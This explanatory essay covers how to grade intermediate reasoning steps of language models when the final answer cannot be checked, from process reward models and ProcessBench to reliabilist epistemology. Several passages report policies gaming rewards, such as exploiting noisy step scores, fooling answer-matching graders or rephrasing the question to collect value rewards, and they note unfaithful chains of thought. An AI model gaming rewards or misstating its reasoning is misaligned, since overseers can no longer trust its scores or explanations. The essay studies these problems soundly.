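# What makes an intermediate reasoning step correct when the outcome cannot be verified

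## Step-by-step supervision and the missing answer key

Process supervision trains or checks an AI system by grading the individual steps of its written reasoning, while outcome supervision grades only the result. Researchers developed both methods while working on language models that solve mathematics problems, where one bad line can ruin a long solution and the correct final answer is usually on record. Many of the tasks that people now give to language models have no recorded answer, which makes it much less clear what a grade on a single step means.

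Language models perform better on many problems when asked to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. These steps may not match the model's internal computation, so people who grade them are evaluating only the written text.

Reinforcement learning from a reward turns such documents into training material. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several solutions to the same problem. Each solution receives a numerical reward, and an update to the model then makes high-scoring solutions more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a checker, a procedure that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the generated code against tests (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, takes each solution's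 reward, subtracts the average of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight solutions are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. That number applies to every word of the solution, so if a right solution contains a mistake in its third line, the update reinforces the mistake along with the correct lines.

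### Outcome and process reward models

A checker only works where there is a key or a set of tests, and a new question often comes with neither. A reward model is a way round this: a model trained to predict the grade. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define the two main types. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes the problem *p* and the whole solution and returns a single score. A process reward model (PRM) returns a score for each step, based on the problem and the steps so far:

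ORM: r = R(p, τ₁, …, τₙ)

PRM: rᵢ = R(p, τ₁, …, τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the *i*-th step and *n* is the number of steps. What counts as one step depends on how the solution is split, often at line breaks.

One main use of step scores is choosing among sampled answers. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied the step scores to get a solution score, which is the estimated probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each come to about 0.60 and twenty to about 0.36, so the product slightly penalizes long solutions. With up to 1,860 samples per problem, their PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of a held-out set of competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the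 PRM reached 72.9%, an ORM 63.8%, and choosing the most common answer 61.3%. The other main use is guiding a search, by dropping weak partial solutions before the policy finishes them.

The case for step scores is weaker in training, their other use. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) built solutions step by step, each time sampling 96 candidate steps from a policy and keeping the one that the PRM scored highest. They then trained the policy on the finished solutions. The resulting model got 12.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for a model trained similarly with an ORM that picked among whole solutions. Liu and colleagues also find, across the later literature, that PRMs are often the better choice for selection but that outcome rewards can beat them in reinforcement learning. Step scores are noisier,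 and a policy under training can learn to exploit the noise, raising its score without reasoning any better.

### How people labelled steps

Before a PRM can learn to judge steps, someone has to label which ones are right. At DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a grade-school word problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first "major mistake". The instructions defined this as a step that states something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

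The same project measured how often solutions with right answers contained wrong steps. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and one trained on final answers alone got a similar 23.5% wrong. But among solutions with right answers, 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's contained an incorrect step. These figures are rough, since the raters often disagreed and the ranges overlap. In one example, a model was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and got the right answer, twelve.

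Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the exercise on harder problems and at a far larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also moves towards the solution, and negative otherwise. For example, if a problem leads to the equation 5x = 2(3x − 7), "So 5x = 6x − 14" would be positive, a line that merely restates the equation would be neutral, and "So 5x = 6x − 7" would be negative. The paper also describes neutral as a label for ambiguous cases, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Counting neutral steps as good gave the 78.2% above, and counting them as bad made little difference, giving 77.4%. For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step.

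*VersaPRM* (2025) later applied a similar scheme beyond mathematics, sorting steps into GOOD, OK and BAD. A GOOD step must be accurate, fit what precedes it and head in a sensible direction, even if that direction later proves wrong. It must also be easy to check, and a step that would take extensive effort to verify counts as BAD. This last rule is convenient for the grader, but it makes the grade depend partly on how hard the step is to check.

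Human labels are expensive, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the many attempts to do without them. One influential group of methods has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the answer in the answer key.

### Measuring a step grader with ProcessBench

If a model grades the steps, someone has to check how well it grades. The usual test in mathematics is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions that twelve open language models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. For each solution, the grader must identify the first step that contains an error or say that there is none. The benchmark ignores later steps because it is debatable whether they are correct. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid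 but use the wrong number.

The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which the grader finds the right step, and *b* the share of sound solutions that it passes. Then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

This F1 penalizes graders that do well on sound solutions but poorly on flawed ones, or the reverse. It differs from the usual F1, which combines precision and recall. On the grade-school problems, one 7-billion-parameter model passed every sound solution (b = 100%) but located only 15.5% of the errors. Its F1 is 26.8, while an ordinary average of the two percentages would be about 58.

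In the original tests, a PRM trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5 over the four problem sets, and a well-known PRM trained on automatic labels averaged 31.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that Zheng and colleagues prompted to critique each solution, scored 87.9. Specialized graders have improved since. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report a score of 75.8 for a PRM that reads the later steps before judging the current one. They argue that a PRM that can't see the later steps tends to mistake an exploratory detour for the first error.

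Among the benchmark's solutions with the right final answer, annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of cases on the easiest problems and 51.8% on the hardest. If an outcome reward had checked only the final answer, about half the solutions it accepted on the hardest problems would have contained flawed reasoning. The solutions came from 2024 models, so the shares may well differ for newer ones.

Zheng and colleagues relied heavily on the answer key to build this test of steps. They used it to balance right and wrong answers in the sample. Their annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly because no three annotators agreed, even with up to five per solution. They also discarded the rare cases, under 1%, in which the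 annotators found no error but the final answer was wrong. PRM800K also relied on the key. Its labellers saw the correct final answers, and most of the solutions they received had final answers that were wrong according to the key but high ratings from the current PRM.

### Four kinds of non-verifiable task

A task is non-verifiable when no reliable checker of the final result is available at the time of grading. Authors define the term differently. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reserves it for tasks with subjective criteria, such as aesthetics or creativity. Yang and colleagues use it more broadly, including tasks with several valid outcomes whose quality may depend on context, preferences or long-term consequences. It helps to separate four situations because they need different remedies.

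In the mildest case, the correct answer is known and written down, but the checker fails to match a response to it. If the key for a question about library opening hours reads "half past nine on weekdays", a program that compares strings will reject "9:30, Monday to Friday". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) measured three rule-based matchers on a dataset with varied answer formats. Nearly everything they accepted was correct, but they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces such false negatives mainly to natural-language wording in the answer or the key. A language model can do the matching instead, but the policy being trained may learn to fool it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* detected such reward exploitation in some of its training runs.

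Other tasks have many acceptable answers. If a tenant wants a letter asking the landlord to repair a leak, hundreds of different letters would do, and likeness to any one of them is a poor measure of quality. A task with many acceptable answers can still have a checker. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, points out that countless programs can meet the same specification and that a test suite handles them all, since it checks what a program does regardless of how it is written, but there is no such test suite for the letter. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) observes that writing tasks may have several requirements at once, which a yes-or-no match cannot separate.

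Sometimes the right answer becomes known only after the reasoning has to be graded. A couple choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage rate will not know for ten years which was cheaper. Majumdar has a similar category, "ideally verifiable" tasks, where the right output would be determined if all the relevant context were available. Medical diagnosis is an example, because more tests can help. The mortgage fits less well, because no test can reveal future interest rates. In both cases, good reasoning under uncertainty sometimes leads to the worse choice, so even the eventual answer would be an imperfect measure of the steps.

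Finally, people may disagree about what counts as good. If half the guests at a wedding find the best man's speech hilarious and the other half find it cruel, neither time nor more information about the speech will settle the disagreement. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), which asks that a program check each task almost without error, tells task writers to reject subjective requests such as "make this game more fun". That is sensible for a benchmark, but it doesn't help someone who wants a more enjoyable game. Majumdar treats such tasks as permanently limited and notes that the best scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum. This is weak evidence, since a noisy grader could produce the same plateau. Even without that evidence, a grade means little when competent readers apply different standards, unless someone specifies whose standard it uses.

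Real tasks often mix these. The landlord letter has many acceptable versions, people will disagree about its tone, and no one will know for a few weeks whether it works.

### What the key was holding together

Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback otherwise. By this rule, step grading matters most where there is no answer key. Yet the people who labelled steps for their study, for PRM800K and for ProcessBench could all see the final answer or a full reference solution.

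Besides helping tired annotators, the answer key made it less urgent to say exactly what the labels meant. DeepMind's definition of a major mistake covers both false statements and steps in the wrong direction, and a positive label in PRM800K means that a step is correct and makes progress. Liu and colleagues divide automatic step labels into those that estimate a step's expected contribution to the final answer and those that record whether the step itself is correct. In mathematics the two tend to agree, because a false step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM, which had learned only from final answers, agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%), but they warned that this might not hold in other domains.

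*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that without a ground truth, a grader cannot tell an invented but plausible step from a valid one from the text alone. This is a little too strong, since contradictions are visible in the text and a grader may be able to look facts up, but it applies well enough to the landlord letter. Suppose the model writes, while planning the letter, "Mention that the leak has reached the neighbour's ceiling, because landlords act faster when other tenants are affected." The claim about the ceiling may be true or made up. The advice may improve the letter even if the reason given for it is wrong, and the letter may succeed or fail for unrelated reasons. Being well supported, being helpful and leading to a good result are separate properties, and there is no known correct answer to connect them, so a score of 0.8 for this step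 is ambiguous unless the grader specifies what it measures.

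## Valid, useful and successful steps

The three properties that a step score might track are called validity, usefulness and value.

A step is valid if its factual claims are true and it follows from, or is adequately supported by, what precedes it. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call a step "grounded" if it agrees with the question and any documents supplied, and keep "valid" for the inference. In their terms, a step that copies a number wrongly from the question is ungrounded, and one that adds the right numbers wrongly is invalid. The wider definition is more practical because someone who relies on a step needs both properties.

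Value and usefulness concern what happens after a step. Let *s* be the problem together with the steps so far, and *a* the next step. A particular model then continues from there to a final answer.

Q(s, a) = the probability that the model reaches the right answer after taking step *a*

V(s) = the average of Q(s, a) over the steps the model might take from *s*

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value just after the step, and V is the value just before it. Their difference, A, is the step's usefulness, which reinforcement learning researchers call its advantage. Unlike validity, all three depend on the model that continues the reasoning, so a step that helps a weak model succeed may make no difference to a strong one.

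### Why did the fish die?

An investigator wants to know why the fish in a lake died, and a language model reasons from the case file. The possible causes are low oxygen, a pesticide and a disease. Suppose the cause was low oxygen and the model, given only the file, would name it 40% of the time. Then V(s) is 0.40 before the first step. The table lists five first steps the model might write, with made-up probabilities.

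| First step | Valid? | Q(s, a) | A(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is low oxygen, a pesticide or a disease. | Yes | 0.40 | 0 |
| The dead fish are floating, and only fish that lacked oxygen float, so the cause is low oxygen. | No | 0.95 | +0.55 |
| Eight species died in one night. A disease usually takes longer and spares some species, so disease is unlikely. | Yes | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| A pesticide should have left residue in the water or the gills. The laboratory found none, so a pesticide is unlikely. | Yes | 0.65 | +0.25 |
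| A farmer sprayed the next field on Monday, which makes a pesticide more likely. | Yes | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The first step is true but useless, because the file already lists the candidates. The step about floating fish has by far the highest value, but it is wrong because dead fish can float regardless of what killed them. The model reached the right answer by luck, since it would have written the same sentence if pesticide had killed the fish.

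The step about the eight species is valid and useful, but the chain it belongs to may still fail. Suppose the model next misreads "< 0.1" in the laboratory report as a positive result, when it means that the laboratory detected nothing, and then blames a pesticide. The value rises from 0.40 to 0.55 after the species step, falls to 0.05 after the misreading, and ends at 0. An outcome reward would penalize all three steps equally, whereas a reward based on the changes in value (+0.15, −0.50, −0.05) would penalize the misreading most. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly argues that chains in training data may contain many correct, reusable steps even when their final answers are wrong.

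The residue step is sound even though the candidate it tests turns out to be false, because it never asserts that a pesticide killed the fish. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tell annotators marking errors in physics solutions to treat an approach that is proposed, found inadequate and dropped as exploration, but to count a false claim made along the way as an error. It is harder to decide how much credit a refuted candidate deserves than whether the refutation is valid.

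The last row is perhaps the hardest to capture in a single score. The spraying happened and makes a pesticide more likely, and an investigator who left it out would be careless. Mentioning it lowers the chance of success only because the evidence happens to point to the wrong answer.

The last column shows changes in value. The value after one step is the value before the next, so the changes over a whole chain add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the starting value. Every chain that ends with "low oxygen" therefore has a total change of 1 − 0.40 = +0.60, including the one about floating fish. Measuring progress spreads the credit for the outcome over the steps, but it can't give a lucky chain less total credit than a sound one.

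### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards should measure progress. They want a policy that finds right answers, and they point out that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. A grader that punishes such steps could prevent the model from reaching the solution.

They prefer the change in value to the value itself because of how each affects beam search, which keeps a few partial solutions, extends each with several candidate steps, and again keeps only the best few. In their example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising partial solution, while another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking by value (Q) keeps the first step and discards the second, because Q combines the merit of the step with the merit of everything before it.

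Training on Q can go wrong in another way. When the team rewarded a policy with Q measured under a strong model, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. In the lake example, an expert model might find the cause 90% of the time from the file alone. The policy would then receive a reward of 0.9 for listing the candidates and another 0.9 for listing them again, although the advantage of both steps is zero.

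Jia, Rakhlin and Xie later supplied some theory for this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025). They prove that maximizing the total advantage, measured under any model, leads to the same best policy as maximizing the final outcome, because the two totals differ only by a constant, as the sum above shows. They also prove that rewarding Q can lead to a worse policy. So an advantage reward is safe in principle, and it can change how quickly the policy learns but not what it should finally do.

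This is where the choice of model comes in. Setlur and colleagues measure progress under a separate model, the prover, and score each step with

Q(s, a) + α × Aₚ(s, a)

where Q is the value under the policy in training, Aₚ is the advantage under the prover, and α sets the weight of the second term. If the policy served as its own prover, the extra term would add nothing new. Its advantage is Q minus V, and V is the same for every step the policy could take at that point, so training would favour the same steps as before. A policy that almost always fails has an additional problem, because its own advantages are close to zero nearly everywhere.

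A prover can also be too weak or too strong. A very weak one fails from every starting point and a very strong one succeeds from every starting point, so in both cases the step makes no difference. To get provers of different strengths, the team lets a model write K continuations and keeps the best. If a single continuation succeeds with probability Q, and the selection is perfect, the chance of success becomes

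1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ

If a good step has Q = 0.30 and a poor one has Q = 0.10, the gap between them is 0.20 with K = 1. The gap grows to 0.42 with K = 4 but shrinks to 0.03 with K = 32, because the prover then succeeds almost every time after either step. In the team's search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, K = 4 did better than both K = 2 and K = 32.

The prover can even be weaker than the policy. A 27-billion-parameter policy improved more with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with the 27-billion-parameter model as the prover. According to the team's analysis, a good prover should distinguish sharply between the steps the policy actually takes and should not rank them too differently from the policy's own advantages, but a stronger model won't necessarily meet either condition.

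Running a prover at every step takes a lot of compute, so Setlur and colleagues trained PRMs to predict the prover's advantages and called them process advantage verifiers. They tested the verifiers on competition mathematics problems with Gemma 2 models of three sizes. Beam search with the verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, accuracy was more than 6% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the policy needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2%.

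These 2024 results come from fairly small models, and every training problem had an answer key. The team also had no method for choosing a new prover as the policy improves.

In a later, less encouraging test, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the simple search task of finding the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the tip of one branch. On small graphs, where the model already succeeded about 20% of the time, progress rewards worked, but so did ordinary outcome rewards. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, the model never succeeded and progress rewards didn't help, even though rewards for partial progress ought to be most valuable on problems this hard.

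Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers, built from models that solved about 65% and 85% of the large graphs. The provers gave non-zero advantages about half the time or more, yet the policy solved nothing and often degenerated into repeating characters. They suspect the provers were too unlike the policy. The provers may also have been too strong, because each took the best of four attempts, which would raise a 65% success rate to about 98% if every graph were equally hard. Mixing in easier graphs and rewarding only the outcome did work.

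This evidence comes from one toy task and one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own version of the method because no official code was available. It suggests that a suitable prover is hard to find when the policy starts from nothing, but it doesn't refute the original results.

### How often right answers come with poor reasoning

If luck like that in the floating-fish example were rare, grading steps by value would be nearly as good as grading them by validity. Published estimates of how often right answers come with faulty steps vary widely. In ProcessBench, the share depended heavily on how hard the problems were. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a share of 50–69% for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. That figure counts every right answer whose reasoning scored below 0.8 on the study's own scale, so it depends on that cut-off.

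*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, found that 49.5% of chains with at least one step unfaithful to the documents still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model ignored the text and used something it remembered, which happened to match the answer key. In other cases it made a mistake and then corrected it.

Memory seems to matter in mathematics too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions that jump to the right answer without a valid derivation. When models had to answer these problems with no written reasoning, the right answer was among their top guesses 83% of the time. Many of the answers were expressions or large integers, so blind guessing is an unlikely explanation.

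The most informative evidence on stronger models comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who collected 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had physicists and language models look for the first false step. About one in six of the solutions with a right answer (24 of 154) contained an error, but most of these errors had little effect. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were corrected by the model, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the answer asked for.

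Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. One question, about a mute (a small weight that players fix to the bridge of a violin), asked in part whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down", reasoning that the amplitude of the vibration falls. The frequency does fall, but for a different reason.

So one in six right answers contained a false step, and about one in eighty rested on a bad argument. The first figure matters to a student who copies out a solution, because it includes false side remarks. These mostly don't matter to an engineer who just needs the number. Yeadon and colleagues also warn that the reference answers were available during labelling, which may have made subtle errors in solutions with right answers easier to miss.

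### What outcome rewards do to the written reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) used two measures to test whether training on outcomes improves the reasoning along with the answers. Neither measures validity, but both bear on whether the steps contribute to the answer.

The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), asks whether the model's answer depends on what it wrote. The researchers cut the chain off after its first *k* tokens (word fragments), force the model to answer, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full chain:

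CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p)

Here T is the length of the chain, pₖ is the probability after *k* tokens, p is the probability after all of them, and JS is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. If the model would have said "low oxygen" just as confidently before writing anything, CIR is zero and the steps have no effect on the answer.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether an outside reader could get the answer from the chain. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing.

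Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1. To see whether the model needed the reasoning, they trained it again to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering was about as accurate, and slightly better on average. On tasks where either measure had ended high, accuracy was 0.18 higher when the model was trained with reasoning. In one extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

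On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, however, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56. This is probably because the model couldn't solve these problems without working them out, so rewarding the answer indirectly rewarded the working. Among the puzzles, both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. All the models in the study had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently.

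Two remedies helped. On eight of the worst tasks, the team first trained the model to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, without the final answers. With 64 examples, SR ended around 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 with none. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. But neither remedy guarantees that the steps are true. The floating-fish argument would score well on both measures, because it changes the model's answer and any reader can infer that answer from it.

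### Which property to grade

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, disagree with Setlur and colleagues and argue that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model should predict success. They regard future success as a noisy guide to present correctness, because a capable model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct step. In their labelling experiment, PRMs trained on sampled continuations were worse at locating errors than PRMs trained on human labels.

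The distinction affects how step scores should be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, but not if the scores are values. Suppose the model rules out disease, then rules out a pesticide, then names low oxygen as the cause, with values of 0.55, 0.80 and 1. The last value is 1 because the chain has succeeded, yet the product is 0.44. Each value already takes account of everything that may follow, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last one. In their tests, this worked better for PRMs trained on sampled continuations.

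They also tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a faulty step, where a step can have one of the two properties without the other. A widely used PRM trained on labels from sampled continuations found the faulty step in 13.9% of cases, averaged over the four problem sets, and a PRM trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. The team's own two models, trained only on data where sampled continuations and a language-model judge agreed, found it in 53.9% and 58.1%. Lee and Hockenmaier take this combination's success as a sign that validity and usefulness are complementary.

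The two camps have different goals, and each is largely right about what suits its own. When the goal is to find an answer that a checker will test at the end, it makes sense to reward progress. Lucky steps then do little harm, because the checker catches the wrong answers they sometimes lead to. For example, someone searching for a program that passes a set of tests can tolerate a lot of bad reasoning along the way.

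Validity matters more if people will rely on the reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the examples of debugging, education and tool-using agents, where one wrong step can do damage even when the final answer is right. In the lake case, the town council might read that floating fish prove a lack of oxygen and correctly install an aerator. But it might apply the same rule the next time fish die, when the cause is a pesticide spill.

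Without an answer key, the investigator can't yet calculate the values in the table, because that requires knowing that the cause was low oxygen. But the investigator can look up today whether dead fish float only when they lacked oxygen. Validity is not always so easy to settle. If a laboratory finds no residue, a pesticide is less likely to be the cause, but some pesticides break down within days, and the definition of a valid step sets no threshold for adequate support.

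## What epistemology says about a justified step

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long debated when a belief is "justified", or adequately supported. A justified belief can be false. For example, a doctor who reads a good test correctly may still reach the wrong diagnosis. So a reasoning step can be justified even when nobody knows the right answer.

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, counts process reliabilism among the leading theories of justification. Its central idea is that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but a grader can still apply the idea to written steps by asking how often the sentences a model produces in a certain way are true.

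### Reliable inferences

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) argues that beliefs from guesswork, wishful thinking or hasty generalization seem unjustified because these processes often lead to error. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth, so the beliefs they produce seem justified. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because close looks mislead people less often.

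Reasoning needs a different measure, since even a perfect inference can produce a false conclusion from a false premise. Goldman calls an inference conditionally reliable if enough of its conclusions are true when its inputs are true:

conditional reliability = P(conclusion is true | premises are true, inference of this kind)

A conclusion is justified if it results from a conditionally reliable inference and the beliefs it is drawn from are also justified. The chain of inferences starts from beliefs that don't rest on other beliefs, such as those from perception, and these must come from an unconditionally reliable process. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to perception is perhaps copying a figure from a case file.

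One step in the lake investigation was "The laboratory found no residue, so a pesticide is unlikely." To check it, a grader could collect past fish kills in which a laboratory found no residue and count how many had a cause other than a pesticide. If 92 out of 100 did, "unlikely" seems fair. For the step about floating fish, the grader would collect cases in which the dead fish floated. If low oxygen was the cause in only 40 of 100, the conclusion "so the cause is low oxygen" is badly supported.

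Conditional reliability differs from value, which depends on where the step leads. The floating-fish step had a value of 0.95 but a conditional reliability of only 0.40. The step about the farmer's spraying lowered the chance of success, but its inference is good. Conditional reliability also doesn't change when a stronger model takes over the rest of the reasoning.

Goldman's theory turns "adequate support" into a frequency, which people can measure and set a limit for. He doesn't set that limit himself, so the definition of validity still lacks a threshold. He argues that perfect reliability isn't necessary and that the ordinary notion of justification is too vague to fix a number.

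Goldman's account also clarifies how to judge the steps after a mistake. Suppose a solution contains a wrong number, followed by correct algebra that uses it. On Goldman's full theory, the later steps are unjustified because they rest on an unjustified belief. DeepMind's annotators were close to this standard when they counted everything after the first major mistake as incorrect. Goldman also describes a weaker notion, "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism", which considers only the last transition. By that standard the algebra is justified, and a teacher who gives marks for correct working after a mistake is applying it.

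Even Goldman's full theory can count the conclusion of a long chain of inferences as justified when the chain as a whole is unreliable, because each inference can still be reliable on its own. Goldman acknowledges this problem in a note and replies that he is describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about such cases. Someone who has to act on the conclusion should want a stricter rule that also requires a minimum reliability for the whole chain.

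Goldman also requires that the good process actually cause the belief, which is harder to apply to language models. If a person has excellent grounds for a conclusion but accepts it for an unrelated bad reason, the belief is unjustified. Written steps may fail this requirement, since *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to evidence that chains of thought often make false claims about why a model said something. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) calls a system faithful only if its underlying computations mirror logical validity.

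A grader who sees only the text can judge whether the argument would justify the conclusion for someone who relied on it. That may be enough for a town council that checks the argument itself. A developer who wants to know how well the model will do on the next lake also needs to know whether the argument influenced the model's answer.

### The generality problem

Only kinds of process can be reliable, because a single event happens once and has no success rate. But every event belongs to many kinds. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree nearby. Her belief comes from vision, which is fairly reliable. It also comes from recognizing the shape of a maple leaf, which is more reliable, and from identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a window pane), which is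 usually unreliable. Smith's belief is obviously justified, but reliabilism gives that result only after someone specifies which kind of process counts.

The same difficulty arises for a model's steps. Suppose the model writes, "Last August the neighbouring lake lost 2 milligrams of oxygen per litre overnight. This lake has twice as much algae, so it lost about 4, which took it from 7 down to 3." The table gives made-up success rates for the model's past steps with true premises.

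| Kind of step | Past steps checked | Conclusion true |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2,000 | 99% |
| Chemistry | 400 | 86% |
| Argument by analogy | 150 | 62% |
| Oxygen loss estimated from a neighbouring lake | 3 | 67% |

If the grader passes a step when its kind is at least 80% reliable, this one passes as arithmetic and as chemistry but fails as an argument by analogy. The last row describes the step most closely, but three cases are far too few to estimate reliability. The narrowest possible kind contains only this step, so its success rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the conclusion is true, which is what the grader wanted to find out.

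Using the lowest broad rate seems right for this step, because the conclusion depends on the analogy no matter how good the subtraction is. But the same rule would make Smith's belief about the maple tree unjustified, since people rarely identify trees through solid obstructions.

Conee and Feldman want a general rule for choosing the kind of process, one that gives plausible verdicts and doesn't tacitly rely on another theory of justification. They argue that no proposed rule succeeds. Everyday categories such as "a quick glance" are too broad, because a quick glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has.

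Very narrow categories fail for a different reason, which is that they can make bad reasoning count as reliable. In one example, Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves with exactly that look, so a process defined by that look and that conclusion is always right, even though the numerology is nonsense. In mathematics, if the definition of a process includes its conclusion, and the conclusion is a theorem, then every route to it is perfectly reliable, including a guess, so a grader using such narrow categories would be marking only the conclusion.

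In *Internalism and Irrationality*, Wallis proposes letting the task determine the category of process being judged. A city-dweller might recognize red barns without fail but be unreliable with barns of other colours. If the task is to say whether a particular red building is a barn, the relevant process is the one for red buildings, which is reliable, but counting all the barns in the county also involves recognizing barns of other colours, so the relevant process for that task is unreliable. This approach is useful for step grading because it requires the grader to say what the score is for. It doesn't settle every case, and Wallis accepts that informed people may still describe a task differently.

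A grader could instead classify inferences by their pattern, such as "no residue found, so probably no pesticide". Conee and Feldman object that reliabilism would then amount to the familiar view that a belief is justified if it follows from justified beliefs by an inference likely to preserve truth. This objection matters to a philosopher who wants to explain justification through psychological processes, but the familiar view may be good enough for grading written steps. The grader would still have to choose how finely to divide the patterns.

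Philosophers also disagree about who has to solve the generality problem. Bishop argues that some version of it affects every plausible theory of justification, because anyone who defends a belief by citing a method's reliability has to explain why that method's success rate is the relevant one. Conee replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013) that reliabilism has a generality problem of its own. Graders face Bishop's version either way, because a developer who defends a step by saying that the model is right about chemistry 86% of the time has to explain why "chemistry" is the right description.

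### The clairvoyant and the deceived thinker

Some philosophers think a belief can be reliable and still unjustified. In a 1980 article, Laurence BonJour described Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, though he has no other evidence about where the President is. BonJour argues that the belief is irrational from Norman's own point of view, since to him it is no better than a hunch.

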